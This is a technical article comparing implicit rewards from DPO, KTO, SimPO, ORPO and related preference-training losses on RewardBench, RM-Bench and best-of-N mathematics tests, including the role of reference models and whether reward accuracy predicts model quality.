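| Reasoning | 1,431 | Working code and buggy code, or a correct and an incorrect mathematics solution |
| Prior Sets | about 17,200 | Two responses that people compared for an earlier dataset |

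Each section's score is its ranking accuracy, and random guessing scores 50. Within Reasoning, mathematics and code count equally. In the overall score, Prior Sets counts half as much as each of the other sections, partly because its labels are noisy.

An ordinary reward model outputs its scores directly. For DPO-trained and KTO-trained models, Lambert and colleagues compare the summed log-ratios of the two responses.

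A reference model requires little extra memory, because it and the policy can run one after the other. Identifying the reference model can be harder. Lambert and colleagues note that the developers of Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct and the Qwen chat models say only that they used DPO.

### KTO and DPO in the Archangel suite

Contextual AI released the Archangel suite alongside its KTO method. Ethayarajh's *Better, Cheaper, Faster LLM Alignment with KTO* describes 56 models, covering seven sizes and eight training methods. They were trained on three public datasets, Anthropic's dialogue data, Stanford Human Preferences (SHP) and Open Assistant. The model card for *archangel_sft-kto_llama13b* lists the same datasets and gives the loss as supervised fine-tuning plus KTO. The suite also includes models trained only with supervised fine-tuning, such as *archangel sft llama13b*, which are the natural reference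 models for the KTO and DPO versions.

These are the overall RewardBench scores:

| Starting model | KTO | DPO | KTO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 52.1 | 51.9 | 0.2 |
| Llama 13B | 57.9 | 52.8 | 5.1 |
| Llama 30B | 58.9 | 57.3 | 1.6 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 54.0 | 51.0 | 3.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 54.0 | 51.9 | 2.1 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 54.4 | 51.3 | 3.1 |
| Pythia 12B | 49.9 | 49.7 | 0.2 |

KTO leads in all seven comparisons. If each were an independent coin toss, this would happen by chance once in 128 times, but the models share training data and test pairs, so the evidence is weaker than that. The scores are also low. With this many pairs, an overall score has a standard error of a little under one point, so the leads of 0.2 are within the noise, and both 12-billion-parameter models are indistinguishable from random guessing.

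The choice between KTO and DPO also matters much less here than other differences between models. KTO leads DPO by 2.2 points on average. Tulu 2 DPO 13B, which Ai2 (the Allen Institute for AI) trained from a newer Llama model on different data, scores 73.4, about 20 points above Archangel's 13-billion-parameter DPO model, although both use the same loss and scoring rule.

### Where KTO's lead comes from

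The table below gives KTO's accuracy minus DPO's, with the two halves of Reasoning shown separately. The code figures are averages over six programming languages.

| Starting model | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Mathematics | Code | Prior Sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | −1.9 | −0.9 | −9.1 | +25.1 | +0.6 | +0.4 |
| Llama 13B | +12.9 | −5.3 | −11.8 | +51.7 | +1.8 | +1.0 |
| Llama 30B | +15.1 | −4.1 | −7.5 | +7.8 | −1.2 | +1.5 |
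| Pythia 1.4B | +4.4 | +0.6 | +0.3 | +14.1 | +1.4 | +1.2 |
| Pythia 2.8B | −5.0 | +0.6 | +2.6 | +25.2 | −3.7 | +0.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | +2.8 | +2.0 | +2.5 | +8.7 | +2.7 | +2.1 |
| Pythia 12B | +8.1 | −0.2 | −8.1 | −0.5 | +0.2 | +2.0 |
| Average | +5.2 | −1.0 | −4.4 | +18.9 | +0.3 | +1.3 |

Most of KTO's lead over DPO comes from mathematics. For Llama 13B, KTO's reward ranks 81.9% of the mathematics pairs correctly, and DPO's ranks 30.2%. If the Reasoning score used code alone, KTO would lead in four of the seven comparisons instead of all seven, and its average lead would shrink from 2.2 points to 0.1.

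These mathematics scores probably do not measure mathematical judgement. In all 447 pairs, the correct solution is a reference answer from a dataset, while the incorrect one comes from a fine-tuned version of GPT-4. A reward that favours the style of the reference answers can therefore score well even if it does not depend on whether the algebra is correct. Lambert and colleagues themselves warn that the formats in the reasoning section may contain such spurious cues.

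Other scores on the same pairs support this suspicion. The KTO-trained Pythia 1.4B scores 77.6%, higher than GPT-4 Turbo used as a judge (67.3%), but it is at chance on code. One early reward model from the Open Assistant project scores 4.3%. Reversing all its choices would give an accuracy of almost 96%, so some feature must separate the two groups of solutions very well. The same caution applies to the RewardBench mathematics scores that Razin and colleagues reported.

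KTO's lead in Chat is more believable, at least for the two larger Llama models. On a group of 95 Chat pairs from two models whose answers have almost the same average length, KTO's reward is about 15 points more accurate than DPO's for both Llama 13B and Llama 30B. Favouring long answers would help a reward in Chat, but it is unlikely to explain the gap on these pairs.

In Safety, DPO scores higher than KTO for all three Llama models. With Llama 13B, KTO's reward ranks the refusal above the harmful answer in only 21% of the pairs about dangerous requests and 38% of those about offensive ones, compared with 51% and 82% for DPO's. KTO does better on harmless requests that contain alarming words, where the right response is to help, scoring 86% to DPO's 76%. At this size, KTO's reward therefore tends to rank answers above refusals, whether or not the request is harmful.

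With both losses, every Archangel model in this comparison scores below 45% on Chat Hard. Most Chat Hard pairs contain a correct answer and a well-written answer to the wrong question, and both rewards are usually higher for the answer to the wrong question.

Prior Sets is the only section in which KTO leads at every size. It is also the section closest to an ordinary held-out test, because it includes test data from two of the datasets used to train Archangel. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, which has 6,192 test pairs, KTO's reward is more accurate than DPO's in all seven comparisons, by an average of 1.4 points. On SHP, which has 1,741 pairs, it is ahead in six of the seven, by an average of 1.9 points. The controlled training runs provided no such figures for KTO, so these results partly fill that gap.

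The advantage seems real but small, and neither reward scores well. On the helpfulness data, the 14 models score between 50.9% and 56.0%. An ordinary reward model with only 3 billion parameters, named after the same Anthropic dataset, scores 75.7%.

RewardBench includes another KTO model, Eurus-7b-kto, whose developers also released an ordinary reward model, Eurus-RM-7b. The KTO model scores 68.3. The ordinary reward model scores 81.6 and is ahead in every section, by 24 points in Safety and 19 in Prior Sets. But the comparison may not isolate the effect of the loss, since Lambert and colleagues don't establish that the two models had the same training data.

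### Scoring without the reference model

When the reference model is unknown, one can leave it out and compare the policy's own likelihoods. Lambert and colleagues tried this with 14 released models that they treat as DPO-trained. The overall score here is the average of the four core sections, without Prior Sets. It fell for every model, by between 4.5 and 18.0 points. The table shows the change in accuracy for five of the models and the average over all 14:

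| Model | Overall | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | −18.0 | −6.4 | −28.5 | −35.3 | −1.6 |
| Tulu 2 DPO 13B | −15.9 | −10.3 | −19.0 | −36.5 | +2.2 |
| Nous Hermes 2 Mistral 7B | −15.6 | −6.1 | −21.2 | −48.7 | +13.7 |
| Zephyr 7B beta | −10.9 | −9.2 | −16.6 | −18.3 | +0.5 |
| Qwen1.5 7B Chat | −4.5 | +35.8 | −29.9 | −27.9 | +3.9 |
| Average of all 14 | −11.6 | −0.3 | −20.8 | −28.3 | +3.2 |

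Safety fell most in ten of the 14 models, and Chat Hard in the other four. Reasoning improved or changed little, falling by at most 1.6 points.

Lambert and colleagues don't explain this pattern, but it fits the identity that a policy's log-likelihood equals the reference model's log-likelihood plus the log-ratio. Leaving out the reference model therefore adds its log-likelihood to the score. That term is probably a poor guide to whether a request should be refused, which models learn largely from preference training. It is more informative about code, because the working and buggy versions often differ by only one or two tokens, and a model trained on a lot of code tends to give the correct token a higher probability even before preference training.

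Length may contribute too, because Lambert and colleagues' formula for the reference-free score does not correct for it. They built RewardBench so that chosen responses are generally no longer than rejected ones, which limits the effect. But in about a third of the Safety pairs, the chosen response is a helpful answer and the rejected one is a refusal. Some of those refusals are a single short sentence, which will usually have a higher summed likelihood than the helpful answer.

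Removing the reference model raised the Chat scores of the three Qwen models by 25 to 36 points but lowered those of the other 11 models. With the reference model, the Qwen models had scored only 54% to 62% in Chat, while most of the others had scored above 85%. One possible explanation is that the benchmark used the wrong reference model for Qwen, since Qwen's developers didn't say which one they used.

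### Scoring with the wrong reference model

Lambert and colleagues also tested a wrong reference deliberately, by substituting a similar but different base model. Accuracy fell to about the level of random guessing. They don't give figures for individual models, but the algebra shows how this can happen. The score with a wrong reference model is

log π_θ(y|x) − log π_wrong(y|x) = ρ + log π_ref(y|x) − log π_wrong(y|x)

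This is the true log-ratio ρ plus the difference between two reference models. Preference training often changes a response's log-probability by only a few points, while two separately trained models can easily disagree by more. For example:

| | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Policy log-probability | −191 | −197 |
| True reference | −194 | −196 |
| Wrong reference | −182 | −201 |
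| Log-ratio with true reference | 3 | −1 |
| Log-ratio with wrong reference | −9 | 4 |

The true log-ratio and the policy's likelihood alone both rank the pair correctly. The wrong reference reverses the order because it also assigns a higher probability to the chosen response, and by a wider margin than the policy does. Subtracting its log-probabilities removes the useful information the two models share and leaves mostly their unrelated differences. This would explain why using the wrong reference lowered scores more than using none. Without a reference, the 14 models still scored between 60% and 67%.

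### A matched test on RM-Bench

*RM-Bench* provides a cleaner test of the reference model's contribution, because its models share a starting point. Its developers took 13-billion-parameter models from the Tulu 2.5 series, which Ai2 had trained on four different preference datasets. For each dataset they compared an ordinary reward model with a DPO-trained model, scored with and without its reference. These are the average accuracies:

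| Training data | DPO without reference | Ordinary reward model | DPO with reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic dialogue | 54.4 | 60.1 | 62.1 |
| StackExchange | 53.6 | 56.9 | 59.9 |
| Nectar | 44.6 | 54.1 | 58.8 |
| Chatbot Arena | 47.8 | 52.2 | 57.5 |

DPO's reward scored 2 to 5 points higher than the ordinary reward model on all four datasets when computed with the reference model, but ranked last on all four without it. *RM-Bench* attributes DPO's advantage to the reference model.

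Lin and colleagues found the opposite on new datasets, but they did not test mathematics or code separately. Those two subjects make up half of the RM-Bench average, and Razin and colleagues found that DPO's reward was ahead on them after training on chat.

RM-Bench's design makes summed likelihood a particularly weak score. Every correct and incorrect answer appears in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. The benchmark compares each correct version with each incorrect version, so the styles differ in six of the nine comparisons. In the chat section, concise answers average 40 tokens and detailed ones more than 350. A summed likelihood will nearly always favour the concise answer, which is correct in half of these mixed comparisons. Much of the fall towards 50% may therefore come from length rather than the missing reference itself.

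### What these tests imply for SimPO and ORPO

Both tests used models trained with losses that include a reference model. Such losses can leave the rejected response with a higher likelihood than the chosen one. SimPO and ORPO train these likelihoods directly, so the results are not evidence against reference-free losses.

The scoring rule also differed from that of SimPO and ORPO. Lambert and colleagues give the summed likelihood as their reference-free reward, and RM-Bench sets the reference probability to 1, which is equivalent. CPO and SLiC-HF use this rule. A fair test would take a SimPO-trained or ORPO-trained model and rank the benchmark's responses by average log-likelihood.

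Such a test would be easier to run than the one for DPO because it needs only the policy, so it would work even for a released model whose developers never said which model they started from. The full results in the RewardBench paper include many DPO and KTO models but none labelled as SimPO, ORPO or IPO. An IPO model could be scored in the same way as a DPO model, because its reward is also the log-ratio.

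### Implicit rewards and dedicated reward models since 2024

Ai2's announcement of *RewardBench* in March 2024 listed three DPO-trained models among the top five. In a later version of the paper, which included models released up to May, dedicated reward models took the first seven places among open models. The best of them, ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, scored 89.0, and the best DPO-trained model, StableLM 2 12B Chat, scored 77.4. The gap was widest on the older preference datasets, where ArmoRM scored 74.3% and StableLM 48.4%.

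Dedicated reward models have continued to improve, and the tests have become harder. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B led RM-Bench in 2024 with 70.1%, about 5 points ahead of the implicit reward of the best DPO-trained model. On *RMGAP* (2026), which tests how well reward models generalise across diverse preferences, the same Skywork model averages 64.7, while two newer Skywork models of the same size average 68.0 and 70.0. These newer scores suggest that the lead over DPO's implicit reward has grown. RMGAP also has a procedure for scoring DPO-trained models, which still uses the summed log-ratio and requires the matching reference model. On *RewardBench 2*, models score about 20 points lower than on the original. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) reports that most of its prompts have one chosen and three rejected responses, so random guessing gets 25% of those right. These results don't show where SimPO,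 ORPO or IPO would rank, because their rewards would have to be scored on the same tests.

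## Choosing among sampled answers to mathematics problems

In best-of-N sampling, a reward has to find a good answer among many from the same model, whereas RewardBench and RM-Bench only require it to order answers that are already paired. Mathematics suits this test because a program can check the final answer. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, trained the same starting model with DPO, KTO, NCA and cross-entropy, and used each resulting reward to choose among sampled solutions. All four losses use the log-ratio, so the comparison does not cover SimPO or ORPO.

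### Scoring each step of a solution

One wrong step usually spoils a solution, so researchers often use a process reward model, which scores each step separately. Training one normally requires a label for every step, which is expensive. Math-Shepherd labels steps automatically by having a model finish the solution several times from each step and checking which attempts reach the right answer. For a ten-step solution, eight attempts from each step add up to 80 attempts.

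The log-ratio gives step scores without such labels, because it is a sum over tokens and the sum can stop anywhere. For a solution up to the end of step t, define

q_t = β log(π_θ(steps 1 to t | x)/π_ref(steps 1 to t | x))

The score of step t is q_t − q_{t−1}, which is β times the summed log-ratio of that step's own tokens. Yuan and colleagues prove that

q_t = β log E[exp(r(x, y)/β)]

Here r is the log-ratio reward of a finished solution y, and E averages over all the ways the reference model might continue from step t. The proof uses the fact that exp(r/β) is the ratio of the finished solution's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. In the average, the reference model's probabilities for the continuations cancel, leaving the ratio for the partial solution multiplied by the sum of the policy's probabilities for every continuation, which is 1.

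For example, suppose β is 1 and training has doubled the probability of a partial solution that can end in two ways. The reference model gives each ending a probability of 0.5, while the policy gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The finished solutions then have policy-to-reference ratios of 3.6 and 0.4, which average 2, the partial solution's ratio. The partial solution's score, log 2 or 0.69, lies between the plain average of the two final rewards (0.18) and the higher one (1.28).

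Rafailov and colleagues had already interpreted DPO token by token in *From r to Q*. The proof by Yuan and colleagues relies only on the fact that probabilities sum to one, not on the loss, so it covers IPO, KTO and any other loss built on the log-ratio. It also covers two language models that were never trained on preferences. The result therefore guarantees that the step scores are consistent with the reward for the whole solution, but not that this reward is good.

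Yuan and colleagues score a solution by its lowest step score, which can give a different ranking from the summed log-ratio. For example, a solution with step scores of 2, 3, −4 and 3 has a higher sum than one with 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 (4 against 1), but a lower minimum (−4 against 0.2).

### Results for the four losses

Yuan and colleagues had the starting model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, write eight solutions to each of about 33,000 mathematics problems, and checked them against the known answers. For DPO and NCA, they paired correct solutions with incorrect ones. For KTO and cross-entropy, they used all the solutions individually, however many were correct. β was 0.05 throughout.

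They tested the rewards on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, with solutions from three different models. The table gives the percentage of problems solved when the reward chose among 64 solutions, and the average over all three models with 4, 16 and 64 solutions:

| Reward | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (a single sample) | 9.6 | 44.6 | 63.2 | 39.1 |
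| DPO | 28.8 | 57.0 | 72.2 | 50.4 |
| NCA | 28.0 | 55.2 | 71.6 | 49.4 |
| Cross-entropy | 28.0 | 53.0 | 67.2 | 48.4 |
| KTO | 18.6 | 50.8 | 67.2 | 45.7 |
| Math-Shepherd, same training problems | 26.8 | 52.8 | 68.8 | 47.8 |
| AutoPSV, same training problems | 22.2 | 52.2 | 62.4 | 45.7 |
| RLHFlow process reward model (Mistral data) | 30.2 | 50.6 | 71.2 | 49.1 |
| RLHFlow process reward model (DeepSeek data) | 25.2 | 55.8 | 73.0 | 49.1 |
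| Skywork reward model, 8B | 23.4 | 48.2 | 72.0 | 46.8 |
| ArmoRM, 8B | 23.2 | 49.4 | 71.0 | 46.6 |

All four rewards beat a single sample by a wide margin, and DPO's has the highest average in the table. Math-Shepherd and AutoPSV, another method for labelling steps automatically, are the fairest baselines because Yuan and colleagues rebuilt both on their own training data. Math-Shepherd scored slightly lower than cross-entropy despite needing about 39 times as much computation. ArmoRM and the Skywork model did much better than implicit rewards on general benchmarks, but here they score lower than every loss except KTO. They are general-purpose reward models, whereas the implicit rewards were trained only on mathematics.

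The gaps between DPO, NCA and cross-entropy are small, since one percentage point in a single column is five problems. They may also come from the data rather than the losses. On solutions from the 70-billion-parameter model, cross-entropy's accuracy fell from 70.6% with 4 solutions to 67.2% with 64, which suggests its reward gave a few wrong solutions very high scores. Yuan and colleagues then retrained the cross-entropy model with equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions to each problem. Accuracy now rose with more solutions, from 69.4% to 72.0%, and the overall average rose to 49.0%. One plausible reason is that a model trained on unbalanced data can reduce its loss by recognising easy problems, which doesn't help it choose between solutions to the same problem.

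A later comparison supports the view that the data matters more than the choice between these two losses. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, built their training data from one correct and one incorrect solution per problem. On four small and medium-sized models, DPO's reward and cross-entropy's gave similar average best-of-N accuracy: 26.3% and 25.1% on the first model, 46.7% and 46.7% on the second, 7.7% and 8.4% on the third, and 19.9% and 20.3% on the fourth.

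KTO showed the same decline on the 70-billion-parameter model's solutions, from 72.6% to 67.2%. Yuan and colleagues did not retrain it on balanced data, which might have improved its reward too. But it scored 2.7 points below cross-entropy on the same unbalanced data, so the loss itself probably accounts for part of its weakness. A plausible cause is KTO's weak gradient on examples with very low rewards, though nobody has tested this here. Its insensitivity to the size of a majority can't be the cause, because a finished solution is either right or wrong and its label is never split.

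The ranking of the losses also depends on how one uses the scores. On their own, the KTO and cross-entropy rewards did worse than majority voting, which picks the most common final answer. When Yuan and colleagues summed the scores of all solutions with the same final answer, both rewards did better than majority voting, and cross-entropy became the best of the four. Cross-entropy can also train on a single solution per problem, whereas DPO needs pairs.

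Training the DPO model further on step labels from Math-Shepherd did not improve its average, which went from 50.4% to 50.1%. The labels are noisy, however, and Yuan and colleagues say that better ones might help.

### KTO's model as a writer of solutions

Each of these reward models is still a language model and can solve problems itself. Yuan and colleagues tested this on the same 500 problems:

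| Model | Accuracy when writing solutions | Average accuracy when choosing solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct before training | 45.2 | 45.8 |
| KTO | 46.6 | 45.7 |
| NCA | 35.6 | 49.4 |
| Cross-entropy | 28.6 | 48.4 |
| DPO | 25.8 | 50.4 |

The untrained model has no log-ratio yet, so its answers are selected by its own log-likelihood. KTO gave the weakest reward, but its model was the only one that wrote better solutions after training. It gained only seven problems, so it is safer to say that KTO left the model's ability about the same. The declines under the other losses are far too large to be chance. DPO gave the best reward, but its model's score on its own solutions fell 19 points. Losses that gave better rewards generally left models writing worse solutions, though NCA beat cross-entropy on both measures.

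Yuan and colleagues suggest a possible trade-off between the two abilities but don't explain it. One reason may be that DPO can make correct solutions less likely, as long as the probability of incorrect ones falls more. The reward still ranks correct solutions higher, but the policy shifts its probability to other text. This can't be the whole explanation, because NCA and cross-entropy both push the rewards of correct solutions above zero, and the models trained with them also got worse.

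The small β probably made things worse. At β = 0.05, a reward gap of 3 requires a log-ratio gap of 60, which means changing the relative probability of two solutions by a factor of about 10²⁶. KTO used the same β, but its smaller gradients may have changed the model less, which would preserve the model's writing and leave a less informative log-ratio. Measuring how far each trained model moved from the starting model would test this conjecture.

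### Leaving out the reference model

Computing a log-ratio means running two models on every solution, so Yuan and colleagues tried dropping the reference model, both from DPO training and from the scoring afterwards. These are the accuracies with 64 solutions:

| Reference in training | Reference in scoring | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 28.8 | 57.0 | 72.2 |
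| Yes | No | 27.8 | 57.6 | 73.2 |
| No | Yes | 28.4 | 57.6 | 73.2 |
| No | No | 25.6 | 58.2 | 74.0 |
| No preference training by Yuan and colleagues | No | 18.4 | 52.2 | 71.0 |

Removing the reference model made almost no difference. The clearest decline, about 3 points, came from removing it from both the training loss and the reward when choosing among Mistral's solutions. The same change gained 1 or 2 points on the two Llama models' solutions. The fourth row is also a rare test of a reference-free loss, CPO's without the supervised term, scored by its own reward. The test did not include SimPO's length-averaged reward.

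On RewardBench, by contrast, dropping the reference model lowered scores by 11.6 points on average. The best-supported explanation is the difference in tasks, because nearly all of the drop came from the Safety and Chat Hard categories, while Reasoning scores rose slightly. The two results therefore hardly conflict on mathematics and code.

Yuan and colleagues favour an explanation based on the starting model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained on preferences. Choosing answers by this model's likelihood raised average accuracy from 39.1% for a single sample to 45.8%, more than half of the improvement that DPO's reward achieved. If the starting model already gives good steps a high probability, subtracting its log-probability removes useful information.

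The table supports the claim that the starting likelihood was informative, but the role of earlier preference training is conjecture because Yuan and colleagues did not test a starting model without it. The RewardBench results suggest that such training isn't necessary. Zephyr 7B beta and Tulu 2 DPO 13B both began DPO from models with only supervised fine-tuning, and they kept their Reasoning scores without the reference model. Ordinary training on mathematical text may be enough to make the starting likelihood informative.

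The scoring rule could also matter. The RewardBench test used summed log-likelihoods, which favour short answers. Scoring a solution by its lowest step removes part of this bias. If every step has a log-likelihood of −5, a ten-step solution totals −50 and a four-step solution −20, but the lowest step in both is −5. Long steps are still at a disadvantage. The candidates in best-of-N sampling also come from a single model, so they probably differ less in length and style than two answers from different sources. Neither explanation has been tested. Rescoring the same solutions by summed log-likelihood would show how much the step rule contributes.

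### PRIME and later uses in reinforcement learning

A reward model that generates poor text does no harm if a different model generates the solutions. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) uses separate models in this way for reinforcement learning, in a method called PRIME. The policy and the reward model start as copies of one fine-tuned model. In each round, the policy writes four solutions per problem and a program checks them. The reward model trains on the results with cross-entropy. The policy then trains on the program's correctness result plus the reward model's log-ratio for each token.

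Starting from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model, PRIME averaged 41.0% on seven mathematics and coding benchmarks after 240 steps, compared with 36.9% for training on the verdicts alone. It needed 40% as many steps to reach the same training reward, but each step took 680 seconds instead of 531.

Cui and colleagues also tried DPO's loss for the reward model. After 96 steps the policies averaged 32.4% with DPO and 32.3% with cross-entropy, and the team chose cross-entropy because it needs less memory. If the reference model always solves an easy problem, cross-entropy can't make the log-ratios of all the solutions positive, because probabilities must sum to one and training can't raise every solution's probability. This shifts the rewards for the whole problem by a constant, which cancels when PRIME subtracts the average reward of the other solutions to the same problem.

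The reward model needed continued training. Cui and colleagues trained one in advance on 500,000 extra solutions, and its accuracy was high at first, but when they froze it, its accuracy declined as the policy changed. Reward models that kept learning from the policy's current solutions became more accurate. However, in Gao and colleagues' experiments on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, simply updating the reward model drove its accuracy towards chance, because most problems were either nearly always solved or nearly always failed. They fixed this by giving more weight to the rarer outcome and adjusting for each problem's difficulty.

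Several later methods keep the log-ratio but obtain it differently. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) train the reward model with DPO on pairs of successful and unsuccessful attempts at a multi-step task. Their reference model is the previous version of the policy, and they score whole actions instead of tokens. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, their agent succeeded in 86.5% of tasks, compared with 81.5% for PRIME and 77.4% for the same reinforcement-learning algorithm without step rewards. Their method differs from PRIME in the loss, the reference model and the size of the scored unit, so the result doesn't show that DPO trains the better reward.

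Other researchers train no reward model. *Self-Guided Process Reward Optimization with Redefined Step-wise Advantage for Process Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes SPRO, which takes its step rewards from the policy's own log-ratio, and reports results 7.2% better than PRIME's. *EP-GRPO* (2026) uses the same log-ratio but relies on the verdict on the final answer to decide whether a change in a token's probability was an improvement.

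Gao and colleagues question the step scores. Cross-entropy and DPO constrain only the total for a finished solution. Step scores of 1, 1 and 1 therefore give the same loss as 4, −2 and 1, although the lowest-step rule would score the first solution 1 and the second −2. The identity for q_t ties each partial score to the rewards of all possible continuations, but training covers only a few of them.

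Their alternative applies cross-entropy at every point in a solution, with the final verdict as the label and the log-ratio per token as the score. On ProcessBench, where a model must find the first wrong step, this reward scored between 3 and 11 points higher than DPO's on all four models. In best-of-N selection, it gained less than 2 points over DPO's. The log-ratio can therefore locate errors better when the loss trains it to do so, but choosing a finished solution depends much less on how the reward distributes credit within it.

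Gao and colleagues then used the rewards to train policies. The table gives average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems:

| Starting model | Verdict only | Verdict and DPO reward | PRIME | Verdict and their reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 14.5 | 14.0 | 15.2 | 16.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 33.5 | 34.3 | 34.4 | 36.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 4.2 | 4.5 | 3.9 | 4.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.8 | 8.8 | 9.2 | 9.9 |

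PRIME and the DPO reward each beat the verdict alone on only two of the four models, so the gains that Cui and colleagues reported don't carry over to every model. The reward trained at every point beat the verdict alone on all four, but by only 0.1 points on the last.

Process reward models trained on step labels are the main alternative, and the evidence on them is mixed. In *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026), token rewards derived from such a model outperformed PRIME and SPRO on all six benchmarks. But in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026), training a policy on a frozen process reward model's scores made it stop marking its final answers, and accuracy fell to about 4%, even when training also rewarded correct answers.

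## Whether a more accurate reward gives a better model

More accurate rewards usually do not come with better models, and losses with the same scoring rule usually do not produce models of similar quality. This suggests that the quality of a trained model does not depend mainly on its reward. In the tests on sampled mathematics solutions, for example, KTO gave the weakest reward but did not harm the model's own problem-solving.

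### SimPO's win rates

Meng and colleagues credit SimPO's better answers to its more accurate reward. They compared SimPO with other losses in four settings. In the two "Base" settings, they fine-tuned a pretrained model and then trained it with each loss on UltraFeedback pairs. In the two "Instruct" settings, they started from a finished chat model, sampled five answers to each UltraFeedback prompt, and used a separate reward model to pick the best and the worst.

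The table gives length-controlled win rates in per cent on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 questions with its own. Length control corrects for the judge's preference for long answers.

| Method | Scoring rule | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct | Llama-3-Base | Llama-3-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | | 8.4 | 17.1 | 6.2 | 26.0 |
| SimPO | Average log-likelihood | 21.5 | 32.1 | 22.0 | 44.7 |
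| RRHF | Average log-likelihood | 11.6 | 25.3 | 12.1 | 31.3 |
| ORPO | Log-odds | 14.7 | 24.5 | 12.2 | 28.5 |
| DPO | Summed log-ratio | 15.1 | 26.8 | 18.2 | 40.3 |
| IPO | Summed log-ratio | 11.8 | 20.3 | 14.4 | 35.6 |
| KTO | Summed log-ratio | 13.1 | 24.5 | 14.2 | 33.1 |

SimPO beats DPO by 3.8 to 6.4 points. The scoring rule alone can't explain this lead, because RRHF uses the same rule and ORPO's log-odds rank responses in the same order, yet both do worse than DPO in every setting.

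Meng and colleagues also removed SimPO's length normalisation and its margin, one at a time. Without length normalisation, the win rate on Mistral-Base fell from 21.5% to 11.9%, and the model wrote long, repetitive answers. Without the margin (γ = 0), it fell to 16.8%. On Mistral-Instruct, the win rate fell from 32.1% to 19.1% without length normalisation and to 30.9% without the margin.

Removing length normalisation changes the reward itself, so the effect of removing it shows that the reward formula can matter a great deal, at least in a loss without a reference model. The margin is not part of the reward, so the 4.7 points it adds on Mistral-Base come entirely from how it changes training.

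In *RainbowPO*, Zhao and colleagues reproduced SimPO's lead but found that it depended on the training settings and the judge. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs of its own answers. After one pass through the data, SimPO reached 48.0%, DPO 38.0%, KTO 35.6% and IPO 34.8%. ORPO reached 22.9%, no better than the model before training. With three passes and more tuning, DPO rose to 43.7%, while SimPO barely changed at 48.4%. With Llama-3-70B as the judge instead of GPT-4 Turbo, these DPO and SimPO models were almost level, at 60.1% and 60.9%.

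Zhao and colleagues also added SimPO's length normalisation and margin to DPO. Length normalisation raised DPO's win rate from 41.9% to 44.3% and shortened its answers by about 10%. Adding a margin didn't help, and larger margins steadily lowered the win rate. This fits their view that SimPO's margin stands in for a reference model, which DPO already has.

### Ranking accuracy and win rate

SimPO's margin, γ, also provides a direct test of whether accuracy matters, because changing it doesn't change the formula for the reward. As Meng and colleagues raised γ, the reward's ranking accuracy on held-out pairs kept rising, but the model's win rate rose at first and then fell. Beyond that peak, a more accurate reward came with a worse model.

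With a larger margin, the loss continues to push for a wider gap on pairs that the model already orders correctly. The model can widen the gap by making both responses less likely. Suppose the average log-likelihoods start at −1.0 and −1.2 and end at −1.6 and −2.4. The gap has grown from 0.2 to 0.8, but the geometric mean probability of the preferred response's tokens has dropped from 0.37 to 0.20. That probability has moved to other text, and the loss doesn't ensure that this text is good.

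Meng and colleagues saw such a fall in likelihood, and they suggest that there is a trade-off between approximating the true reward and keeping the model's likelihoods well calibrated.

Rafailov and colleagues found a similar disconnect in their Pythia models trained on Reddit summaries. For DPO and SLiC-HF, the accuracy of the implicit reward had little or no correlation with the win rate. For IPO there was a weak positive correlation, but only because larger models both fitted the preferences better and wrote better summaries. Among IPO models of the same size, accuracy did not predict the win rate. Training loss was no better at predicting it.

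These accuracies may come from training pairs, which makes the result weaker evidence than the γ sweep. Both findings also come from changing settings within one loss, so they don't rule out that a large improvement in accuracy, from better data for example, would also improve the model.

### Eight losses after retuning

Since extra tuning halved SimPO's lead over DPO, a fair comparison requires tuning every loss. Gorbatovski and colleagues did this for eight losses in a study presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). In the main comparison, they trained every model with supervised fine-tuning on UltraChat conversations, then with preference training on UltraFeedback. For each loss, they tried at least six values of β, usually with several learning rates.

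ORPO needed two changes to fit this procedure. One was to drop its supervised term, which Gorbatovski and colleagues suspected was redundant. They tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, using UltraFeedback for both stages:

| Training | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|
| ORPO with its supervised term, from the pretrained model | 14.8 |
| ORPO with its supervised term, after separate fine-tuning | 13.4 |
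| ORPO without its supervised term, after separate fine-tuning | 24.1 |
| DPO, after separate fine-tuning | 23.4 |

Dropping the supervised term raised the win rate by almost 11 points. The log-odds score is the same with and without the term, so the original ORPO's weak results are poor evidence of how well the log-odds works as a reward. Meng and colleagues had also started ORPO from a fine-tuned model but kept the term, which may explain much of its poor performance in their table. When Zhao and colleagues added a supervised term to length-normalised DPO, its win rate also fell, from 44.3% to 39.9%.

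The other change was to multiply the log-odds by β, as DPO does with the log-ratio. With a smaller β, a pair's weight in the gradient falls more slowly as the preferred response's lead grows. When that lead is 4 in log-odds, the weight is 0.02 at β = 1 but 0.12 at β = 0.5, the best value for the 8-billion-parameter model. Tuning β added another 3.5 points to ORPO's win rate in the main comparison.

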